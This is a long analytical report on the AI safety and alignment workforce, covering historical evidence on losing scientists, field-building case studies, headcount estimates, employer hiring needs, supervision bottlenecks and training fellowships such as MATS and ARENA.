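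The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss of scientists. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. Most professors were civil servants, and by the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed 18.3% of their mathematics professors. Waldinger could compare departments that lost more than half their staff, such as Göttingen's, with departments that lost nobody.

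Students suffered badly. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) measured each department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. An improvement of one standard deviation raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

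Established scientists were less affected. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2011), Waldinger found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts were no less productive after losing even excellent colleagues from their own university. An earlier version of the paper did find that the quality of a professor's co-authors mattered a great deal, which agrees with the evidence from the sudden deaths.

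Departments as a whole still declined. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lastingly reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced it by only 0.05, and only temporarily. Losing star scientists did much more damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department could therefore decline for decades even though the professors who stayed worked as well as before. If alignment is similar, a developer gains most from hiring strong researchers early, while they still have time to recruit and teach others.

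In a summary for the London School of Economics, Waldinger cautioned that science now depends far more on expensive equipment. Alignment researchers need computing power and access to the most capable models, and a brilliant person may achieve little without them.

These studies all measure publications, citations or careers. They are good evidence that ordinary progress continues after a field loses leading individuals, though the loss does some harm. They cannot rule out that a particular problem needs one person's insight, because nobody can count the discoveries a missing scientist would have made.

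### What a larger workforce can do

Economists often describe research with a formula:

progress per year = *c* × *L*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing knowledge and *c* is a constant. Economists usually expect the exponent *a* to be below one because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, and because later recruits will be weaker if employers hire the best people first. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies the speed by 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.41, so it takes four times the staff to double the speed.

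A project that starts late therefore needs a much larger workforce. Suppose 100 researchers could finish a project in 20 years. If *a* is 0.5, and ignoring the effect of *A*, the same project needs the following workforce when less time remains.

| Years available | Researchers needed | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

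Nobody has measured the exponent for alignment. If it were 0.8, the five-year project would need about 570 researchers instead of 1,600. Larger teams are less efficient whenever the exponent is below one, but how much less depends heavily on its value.

The exponent *b* describes whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. It found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. In these mature subjects, people have already made the easy discoveries. Alignment is younger, and better AI models keep giving its researchers new things to study, so its productivity may not be falling yet. If it later falls in the same way, a workforce that is large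 enough today will become too small.

A larger workforce also has a use that the formula leaves out, which is finding rare people. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 could make a decisive discovery, and nobody can tell in advance who that is. A field of 300 people chosen at random has a 26% chance of containing at least one such person:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

For a field of 3,000, the chance is 95%. So someone who believes in rare talent may have good reason to want a large field. But the calculation assumes that somebody would recognise the discovery, which Yudkowsky doubts.

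### Research that more people cannot speed up

Some work takes years however many people are available, because each step depends on the one before. Alignment researchers call the calendar time it needs "serial time". In *a note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI gave a hypothetical example in which aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

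Forty people could do all of this in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and the other 36 doing five short pieces each. If the dangerous AI is 26 years away, they finish with a year to spare. If it is 24 years away, they fail, even with ten thousand extra researchers. Soares used the example to argue against researchers who justify speeding up AI in general by its benefits for alignment. Even if their work finished all 900 researcher-years of short pieces, it would be a disaster if it left two fewer years for the long ones.

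The example is a strong argument for starting early if alignment really contains long pieces of serial work. According to *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Soares's models for such work were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Both took years of concentrated thought, but neither man worked entirely alone. Einstein had his starting idea in 1907 and reached the final equations in 1915, after his friend Marcel Grossmann showed him the geometry he needed. Grothendieck developed much of his theory with co-authors and a large seminar. The right colleague can therefore shorten serial work, but adding more people doesn't shorten it in proportion to their number.

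People also disagree about which alignment research is serial. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* asked which of Anthropic's projects Soares thought were using up serial time. The company's study of the circuits inside language models seemed to the commenter mainly to speed up work that many people could share. Experiments on model organisms take weeks or months. If most alignment research is like that, hiring late would be wasteful but wouldn't prevent success.

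An early start also has limits. Nobody could have run those experiments in 2012, because the models did not exist. MIRI started many years before the major AI companies, yet Yudkowsky and Soares were disappointed with the results. Years of work on the wrong kind of system may contribute little to the steps that matter. Training researchers is a safer use of early years, since it takes a long time whatever the research turns out to require. Waldinger's students needed good supervisors for years before they became good researchers, and a developer cannot make up that time later unless AI systems can replace the researchers.

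### Building a field on purpose

If a field needs people years in advance, somebody has to attract them before there is much work to show. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined how funders had done this in other fields. Muehlhauser had written the Singularity Institute's recruiting plan in 2012 and was now working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. But he chose his cases partly because good sources existed, and fields that fail early leave few histories, so the methods may fail more often than his examples suggest.

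He looked most closely at bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised moral questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and foundations paid for institutes where they could work full-time. One of these, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of opening. When courts and government commissions later needed experts, the bioethicists were ready to advise them. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984.

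Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without this money, but admits that this is hard to know and that the funders were lucky. The money worked in America partly because no other group there wanted control of medical ethics. In Europe, according to Robert Baker, a historian Muehlhauser quotes, medical societies had kept that control, and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities.

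Muehlhauser's examples of failed field-building are cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. After decades of advocacy, neither had attracted much funding or scientific interest. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the neighbouring sciences, cryobiology and chemistry. Scientists in those fields responded by shutting the advocates out, which deprived them of the people and money they most needed. Both fields may also have stayed small because their central ideas don't work, and Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain how much the quarrels mattered.

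Alignment research risked similar isolation because its early advocates wrote for the public and doubted that mainstream AI researchers could do the work. It is no longer isolated in that way, because the leading AI companies now employ their own alignment researchers.

The American conservative legal movement shows that a field can correct a bad strategy. Its first law firms organised themselves by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a critical report for one of the funders, and over the following years conservative foundations moved their money to groups that followed his advice. The branch of the movement that applied economics to law had done well from the start, and its early members found many easy discoveries. A future dean of Chicago's law school recalled that a major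 journal once accepted his article four days after he had the idea for it.

These successes took decades and were largely gains in influence. Bioethicists succeeded when hospitals and courts adopted their principles, whether or not the principles were right. Alignment researchers can win university posts, funding and the attention of governments and still fail if their methods do not work on a superintelligence. The case studies are therefore better evidence that funders can create a workforce than that the workforce will solve its problem.

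### The Manhattan Project comparison

Calls for a rapid push on alignment often invoke the Manhattan Project, the best-known example of exceptional talent, a huge workforce and a deadline making up for a late start. The American project to build an atomic bomb formally began in 1942 and tested a working bomb in July 1945. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of them ordinary workers, under some of the best physicists and mathematicians alive. John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians on Waldinger's list of dismissals, helped to design the plutonium bomb.

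But scientists had already done much of the serial work by 1942. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In 1939 several laboratories showed that each split releases more neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in 1940 that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of one kind of uranium. Their figure was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the weapon. By 1941 chemists in California had made plutonium, a second possible fuel.

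The remaining work was enormous, but a large organisation could divide much of it. The project tried several methods of separating uranium at once and also produced plutonium, in case one route failed. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field has reached the equivalent of 1942. Those who think it has will want a crash programme, but those who think it still needs discoveries like those of 1938 will expect such a programme to spend most of its money on the wrong things.

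The bomb's designers could also check their progress. In December 1942, a team in Chicago started a controlled chain reaction and measured it. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple design Los Alamos had planned, so the laboratory reorganised around a different one. It tested that design in the desert before anyone used it in war. By contrast, AI developers have no measurement that reliably shows whether a well-behaved model is aligned.

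The physicists did face one danger that they could not test by trial and error. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air and burn the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated, correctly, that the reaction would lose energy too fast to spread. They could calculate this because they had a well-tested theory of the processes involved. Such calculations could still go wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, lithium-7, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Alignment researchers have no comparably reliable theory for calculating what a superintelligence would do.

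## How many people work on AI safety, and who is missing?

Estimates of the field's size usually start from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Besides alignment, AI safety includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and misuse, and AI policy. McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs worldwide. By September 2025 his estimates were about 600 and 500.

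### How McAleese made the count

He listed the organisations he could find, 70 of them technical, and guessed how many people worked full-time on safety at each one from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The largest technical entries were Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 full-time equivalents, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with 31. The non-technical list includes the European Union's AI Office, several think tanks and the protest group Pause AI.

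Guesses like these can be badly wrong. The first version of the list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and the corrected version lists it once with 30. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at a Cambridge research centre, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Part of the apparent growth also comes from a wider search. Growing from 100 non-technical FTEs to 500 in three years would take a rate of 71% a year. McAleese's own fitted growth rate is about 30%, which would have turned 100 into only 220. Most of the other 280 were probably already working in 2022, but he hadn't counted them.

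McAleese's method misses people who work on safety at organisations with another main purpose, especially universities. A machine-learning professor who spends half the week on alignment but doesn't use the label isn't counted. His counts for the university groups he does list may also be too low. He gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 FTEs, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing.

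The figures for the developers look low too. McAleese estimated 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, partly from their published research. Publications are a poor guide to what happens inside these companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, used them to estimate the share of each developer's research that concerned safety, and found that Anthropic's share had clearly fallen. Readers pointed out that it had missed the posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. They added that developers publish little of their work on making their best models more capable, so outsiders can't compare that work with the safety work.

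In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese counts 85 at the first three companies and does not list xAI. Replacing his 85 with her 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890. But Olson does not explain how she counted or what she means by safety, and she may have included people who moderate content or write policy.

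### Why other estimates are higher

Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the whole field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring from roughly the previous three years, lists a reliable 2026 headcount among the missing facts.

Other estimates differ mainly in whom they include. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated in January 2023 that 400 people worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It thought that roughly 800 more worked in complementary roles, and including them triples the total. By early 2026, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the charity put the number of people focused on the most important risks at "a few thousand". It thought McAleese's 1,100 was probably too low because he had counted only organisations that describe their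 work as AI safety.

One of McAleese's readers also concluded that his count was too low. His 2025 analysis gave higher figures for past years than his 2022 analysis had, perhaps because he kept finding people who had already been in the field for some time. If that pattern continues, the reader argued, the true number in 2025 was 50–100% higher than McAleese thought. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a different assumption about how organisations grow.

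Counting authors produces much larger totals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, with 20,690 authors. Fewer than half of the papers were purely about safety, and many of the authors probably wrote one paper and went back to other work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers at the conferences it covers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number roughly doubled every year. The technical workforce on McAleese's list grew by about 21% a year. Safety specialists can hardly have become productive enough to explain the difference, so either people outside his list must be writing many of these papers, or researchers have started to call their existing work "safety".

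Judging by these numbers, somewhere between 600 and 1,200 technical people probably worked on little besides AI safety in 2025, and a few thousand people of all kinds contributed. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000–4,000 employees, according to 80,000 Hours. Whether the field is large enough depends on whether alignment needs many people, as the Apollo programme did, or very few. A commenter on McAleese's post noted that the law of gravitation needed only Newton.

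### Where present growth would lead

If the technical workforce keeps growing by 21% a year from 600, its size after *n* years will be:

600 × 1.21ⁿ

It would double about every 3.6 years. The result depends heavily on the starting number and the growth rate.

| FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 800 | 970 |
| 600 | 21% | 1,060 | 1,560 |
| 600 | 35% | 1,480 | 2,690 |
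| 1,200 | 21% | 2,130 | 3,110 |

A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. At 35%, that workforce would be about 4.5 times as large in 2030 as in 2025, while the safety workforce would be 2.6 times as large.

The 21% comes from a curve that McAleese fitted to past years. He assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. His data therefore show 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, and they make the early field look too big and its growth too slow. The projection also depends on funding keeping pace with the field's growth and on a researcher hired in 2030 being as useful as one hired in 2025.

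The most doubtful assumption is that organisations can absorb the newcomers. Growth of 21% on 600 people would add about 126 jobs in the first year, but research fellowships expected to graduate at least 2,000 people in 2026. Junior posts have plenty of applicants, but employers say they are short of experienced people.

### What employers say they lack

The fullest account comes from MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known training programmes for alignment researchers. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They said that technical organisations were limited mainly by the number of senior people who could supervise others. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations itself, few of them worked on policy, and it has a stake in what employers think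 of training programmes. The interviews updated a May 2024 MATS report, but MATS has not formally checked how well the expectations in that report held up.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* agrees with MATS. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start and who cared deeply about AI risk. Employers often accepted a strong record in another field. BlueDot doesn't say exactly how many managers it interviewed or how it chose them. It also concludes that the biggest barrier for capable outsiders is a lack of context and recommends its own course as the solution, so that conclusion deserves some caution.

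*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 people who run leading organisations. They had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes does not say how many respondents gave each answer, so the shortages are hard to rank. Several respondents said that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough for a job. They excluded technical research from their advice about short courses, so the disagreement with MATS is smaller than it looks. The demand for seniority seems to be strongest in research.

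Job advertisements provide evidence that does not depend on what managers tell interviewers. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Of these, 43% asked for research skills, 24% for policy, 21% for software engineering, 19% for information security and 14% for management, with some postings asking for several. Of the 349 leadership posts, 52% asked for management skills and only about 9% for research.

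Job advertisements are also imperfect evidence. Many jobs, especially senior ones, never appear on a public board, and 80,000 Hours decides which ones to list. Epoch AI cautions in a study of developers' vacancies that postings show which jobs a company is trying to fill, not who already works there. Postings also don't show which jobs are hard to fill, because a research job that attracts a good candidate in a week looks the same as a security job that stays vacant for a year.

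### Why a shortage of supervisors sustains itself

The MATS interviews describe a shortage of senior researchers that perpetuates itself. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation whose senior people are already busy can't take on beginners, even if it has the money. It hires only people who can choose a problem and pursue it without much help, most of whom are already senior. The juniors it turns away don't get the experience they need to become senior, and a few years later the organisation faces the same shortage.

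Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each supervising two juniors. A junior needs four years to become independent, and half of them eventually do. The field then gains about 25 senior researchers a year:

100 × 2 × ½ ÷ 4 = 25

If organisations become more selective and there is only one junior for every two seniors, the gain falls to about six a year. If six of the original hundred also leave each year, for better-paid work or to run organisations, the number of senior people stops growing, however many beginners apply.

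It makes sense for an individual organisation to avoid training beginners. Supervising one takes months of a senior person's time, and another employer may hire the beginner as soon as they become productive. Small non-profits are most at risk of losing people this way because, BlueDot reports, their salaries can't compete with those of big technology companies.

A shortage of supervisors also makes organisations afraid of hiring the wrong person. According to MATS, these organisations most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from someone in the field whose judgement they know. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Three-month research projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or just works well under close guidance.

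Some larger organisations, however, had enough senior staff to train more people but could not get permission to add posts. A field can also get more supervision from its existing senior staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues for more research managers, who keep projects on course and help junior researchers develop. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so more people could do the job.

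This mechanism supports the claim that people must be ready in advance, since supervisors take years to train and money can't quickly buy more of them. It gives little support to the claim that those people must be exceptional. Employers say that research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and scope them well without guidance, is the hardest skill to develop. That could be because few people have the talent for it, or equally because few have had the kind of supervision that helped Waldinger's mathematics students. Interviews with employers can't distinguish between these explanations.

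### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS sorts the people organisations hire into three kinds. A connector starts new research directions. An iterator runs experiments quickly and well within an existing direction. An amplifier helps other people do more, by managing research, coordinating projects or turning technical findings into policy.

Of these types, the connector is closest to the rare researcher Yudkowsky described, although employers set a much lower standard than he does. In late 2025 technical organisations mostly wanted iterators. Teichman explains that a typical organisation began with one connector who had a new idea, then hired everyone else to carry it out. This hiring pattern fits the view that most alignment work calls for capable engineers. It is weaker evidence about what alignment needs, because an organisation will hire for its established programme whether or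 not that programme is the right one.

AI is changing which skills organisations need. Some teams at developers told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that AI agents now built entire features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they could see when the AI's code was badly designed, while juniors tended to accept bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily running of experiments. Teichman adds that developers still want iterators but increasingly look for ones with exceptional research taste.

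Demand for amplifiers was also growing. More projects need more people to manage them, and governments need staff who can turn technical advice into rules.

If these expectations are right, the supervision loop could get worse. Researchers have usually developed research taste by running other people's experiments and seeing which ones worked. If AI does that work, beginners lose the job that paid for their training and much of the practice. But a beginner with a team of AI agents might try in a month what used to take a year and learn faster, provided someone points out the mistakes.

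A reader of the MATS report worried that people would prepare to be connectors or amplifiers and then find that the jobs didn't exist. This is a real risk because organisations have tended to have one connector each, which leaves few such posts. Teichman could offer only his impression that the 2024 report had been right about the direction of change. A forecast of what employers will want in two years is a weak reason for someone planning a career to give up skills that employers want now.

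### Research and implementation inside developers

Developers divide technical safety work between research staff, who invent and test ways of making models safer, and implementation staff, who build those methods into the models customers use. An implementation engineer must reduce harmful answers without making the model less accurate or worse at coding or following instructions, while working in a very large shared codebase. MATS found that this work requires senior software engineers with years of industry experience and that nobody outside the leading developers can study it properly.

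The developers therefore fill implementation jobs largely from their own engineers, who already know the systems. Graduates of outside programmes have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they specialise in something like evaluating language models. This limits how much outsiders can prepare a developer's workforce. A charity can train people to find a better alignment method, but the developer needs its own people ready to put it into a product.

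Implementation work also makes the numbers less certain. An engineer who spends most of the year making a model refuse dangerous requests may not belong to a safety team, and would then be left out of a count based on team membership.

### Shortages outside research

Security may be the largest gap at the developers. Of their 645 postings on the 80,000 Hours board, 49% listed information security skills, compared with 37% for research. If a developer's models are stolen, it cannot control how the thief trains or uses them, however good its alignment research is. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that trained people for this work in spring 2026. Some have since appeared, including M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals that Larkin (2026) lists among that autumn's additions in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*.

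Organisations also struggle to find people to run them. They can usually hire from outside the field for finance and legal work, but programme managers and heads of operations also need to understand AI safety. Most candidates for these roles are either committed beginners or experienced managers with no particular interest in the subject. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field gives researchers more status than managers, so people who might have been good at management try to become researchers instead.

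Policy jobs require knowledge that is hard to get from reading. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how a rule gets made. The interviewees recommended placing people in legislators' offices, agencies and think tanks. Location and nationality shrink the pool of candidates further, because much of the work is in Washington or Brussels and some of it requires citizenship or a security clearance. This explains why the leaders in Barnes's survey found so few European citizens who know about AI. The published evidence on policy hiring is thin, though, and the most comprehensive account dates from 2023.

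*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by the philanthropic adviser Julian Hazell that only 30–60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people distributed $300 million a year, each would be responsible for nearly $7 million on average. Hazell says that good opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to examine them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money, so projects that it won't support have few alternatives.

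People disagree about how much experience a grant-maker needs. 80,000 Hours thinks most should first become experts in the field they will fund. But Hazell took a job at Coefficient Giving straight after his postgraduate studies, and a technical grant-maker there has written that even junior staff can help shape its strategy. Every senior person who becomes a grant-maker also leaves a gap elsewhere.

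The evidence is much weaker for founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data to support the common claim that the field has too few people willing to start organisations. There may be enough potential founders but too little help for them.

### Do employers cause part of the shortage themselves?

All these studies ask employers, and employers have reason to blame the supply of candidates. Critics think the organisations' own habits are partly responsible.

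In interviews in 2026, senior operations staff at AI safety organisations said they made most of their non-research hires through personal connections. They sometimes found it hard to judge candidates from government, consulting or industry. Some managers valued commitment to reducing AI risk above everything else, while others thought accepting the low pay showed enough commitment. A newcomer who cares about the problem but doesn't know the field's vocabulary may look uncommitted.

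A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected strongly to its claim that almost no outsiders had experience in field-building. The reader said that environmental, labour and religious movements have done this work for decades, and that perhaps the field was "not looking in the right places". The author replied that such people exist but are scattered and have job titles that make them hard to find. Another reader complained that most opportunities are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people.

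Even when capable people apply, employers cannot reliably identify them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance. An employer who accepts two people out of several hundred will therefore reject many who would have done the job well. Those candidates may have few other ways into the field, because most organisations rely on the same references and few programmes.

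*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) covers a different source of talent, consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. It estimates how many machine-learning researchers work for these firms and tests their ability with a work trial lasting several days, which doesn't depend on whom the candidate knows. Consultants might do well on engineering tasks that somebody else has defined, but they would need supervision and would not solve the shortage of people who can define the tasks.

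When an employer offers less than the market rate and finds few experienced applicants, part of the reason is that it can't or won't pay more. This applies mainly to non-profits. A large developer can pay senior engineers the market rate, so if its safety teams are short of people, its managers have probably decided to use the money and posts for something else.

The organisations have a reasonable defence. A bad hire is a serious problem when nobody has time to correct the person's work, and in a small team can take up the attention of the only senior researcher. People in the field disagree about how quickly outsiders can learn. Several of the operations staff thought an experienced professional could understand enough about AI safety within weeks, and one described a newcomer who had done so and greatly improved the organisation. An experienced field-builder doubted this was possible without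 a lot of individual mentoring, and mentors are already scarce.

MATS's interviewees suggested ways to assess candidates with less effort. Four-week trial jobs would let organisations assess four or five times as many people, and mentors could write structured evaluations that employers could compare. Both would reduce the number of good candidates the field loses by accident, though neither would add supervisors. Nobody has published a study that follows rejected applicants to find out how many good candidates are lost.

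## Do training programmes produce the researchers who are missing?

A newcomer to AI safety can take an introductory course, learn the engineering at a short bootcamp, spend a few months on research with a mentor and then apply for jobs. Charities and developers run programmes for each of these steps. Together they produce many more juniors than the field's senior researchers are likely to have time for. It is less clear whether they also produce the research leaders employers say they lack.

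### From introductory course to job

Introductory AI safety training is easy to get into. In 2022 BlueDot's founders ran an early version of its alignment course and offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. Larkin reports that by late 2026 BlueDot was recruiting for courses on AGI strategy and on the governance of the most capable models.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programmers the machine-learning skills that alignment research requires. It brought 26 people to London for five weeks in May and June 2026. Applicants need to know Python and some university mathematics, and the programme pays for their travel, accommodation and meals. Anyone who doesn't get a place can work through the same material online. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) announced a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million) to the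 programme.

MATS is the best known of the fellowships that come next. Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project, with a mentor from a developer or a safety organisation and a research manager. For the January 2027 intake, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows can apply to stay for another 6–12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. MATS is a non-profit that raises money from donors. The host of the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, for example, has recommended it for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

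*Astra Fellowship*, by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, describes a similar programme that runs there for five months. Fellows meet a senior expert and a research manager every week.

Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship, in which fellows choose a project proposed by its researchers and get about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces. They therefore learn to do research but get little practice in the company's own codebase, where its implementation staff work.

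| Programme | Length | Pay per month | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Costs only | Charity |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Charity |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | Charity |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $16,700 | Developer |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $29,000–42,000 | Developer |

The residency, which is new, is for people who are already senior in another field.

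Few people go through several training programmes. In a count of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, only 12% had completed another fellowship first, and 11% went on to another afterwards. Someone who completed ARENA, MATS and a MATS extension would spend 10–16 months in training, plus time waiting for each programme to open applications, and would then start work as a junior. A developer that wants independent researchers by a given date must also allow for several years of supervised work after the training.

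### More than 2,000 fellows a year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce that McAleese counted in 2025. Several hundred more will probably finish fellowships in policy and governance.

The best-known programmes account for only a small part of this flow. Three MATS cohorts of 120 people make 360 fellows a year, and Anthropic's 200 fellows in a little under two years add about 120 a year. Most of the rest must come from smaller programmes, many of them probably short, part-time or remote. The total also includes some people twice because they complete two fellowships. It is therefore a poor measure of how many trained full-time researchers the field gains.

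Training programmes reject most of their applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes. Larkin cites estimates of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones, with Anthropic's fellowship lowest at around 1.6%. MATS had some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made offers to about 120 of them, or 5.5%.

MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short and to score the others. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. According to its website, MATS's current process can include a standardised test of research taste. If such a test predicts who later chooses good problems, employers could also use it and rely less on personal recommendations.

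An acceptance rate of 3% doesn't mean that 97% of applicants fail to find a place, because many apply to several programmes. If someone applies to five, each with a 3% acceptance rate, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

Programmes look for similar things, so their decisions are not independent, and an average applicant's chance is probably lower and a strong applicant's much higher. Reviewers with thousands of applications also have little time for each. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests some easy ways to avoid losing the good applicants they miss. A programme could tell applicants when they had met its standard and were rejected only for lack of places, and other programmes could let them skip the first round.

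Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, so adding places might not produce more fellows unless the programmes found more mentors or accepted weaker applicants.

### Who would supervise them?

Fellows need supervision during the programme and for years afterwards. Suppose that a fifth of technical staff are senior enough to supervise and that, as in the earlier example, each can take two juniors for four years. With *S* senior researchers, the number of places that open each year is:

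*S* × 2 ÷ 4

McAleese's 600 technical staff would include 120 seniors, who could take on 60 new juniors a year. The assumptions behind that estimate may be too strict. If each senior could supervise four juniors at a time, and juniors needed close supervision for only one year, the same 120 seniors could take on 480 a year.

The size of the field is also uncertain. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, estimates it at 2,000–4,000 full-time equivalents, though his figure seems to include non-technical work. The last row below is based on 3,000 people, all counted as technical, which is probably too many.

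| Technical staff | Seniors | New juniors a year, strict assumptions | New juniors a year, loose assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 60 | 480 |
| 1,200 | 240 | 120 | 960 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 300 | 2,400 |

The field would have enough supervisors for 2,000 fellows a year only in the most generous case. In the middle row, it would have enough for 120 to 960.

The gap is smaller than this comparison suggests. Some fellows are already experienced, some go into policy, some return to a doctorate supervised by a professor, and others do not intend to stay. But even if only half of the 2,000 wanted a junior technical job, 1,000 fellows would be competing for those 120–960 places.

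The fellowships also need senior people. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, giving 2,000 people a year 12 weeks of mentoring each would occupy about 385 mentors at any one time, which is more than all the seniors in the first two rows. This is possible, because a mentor may give a fellow only an hour or two a week, but many programmes must be offering less mentoring than MATS does or finding mentors elsewhere.

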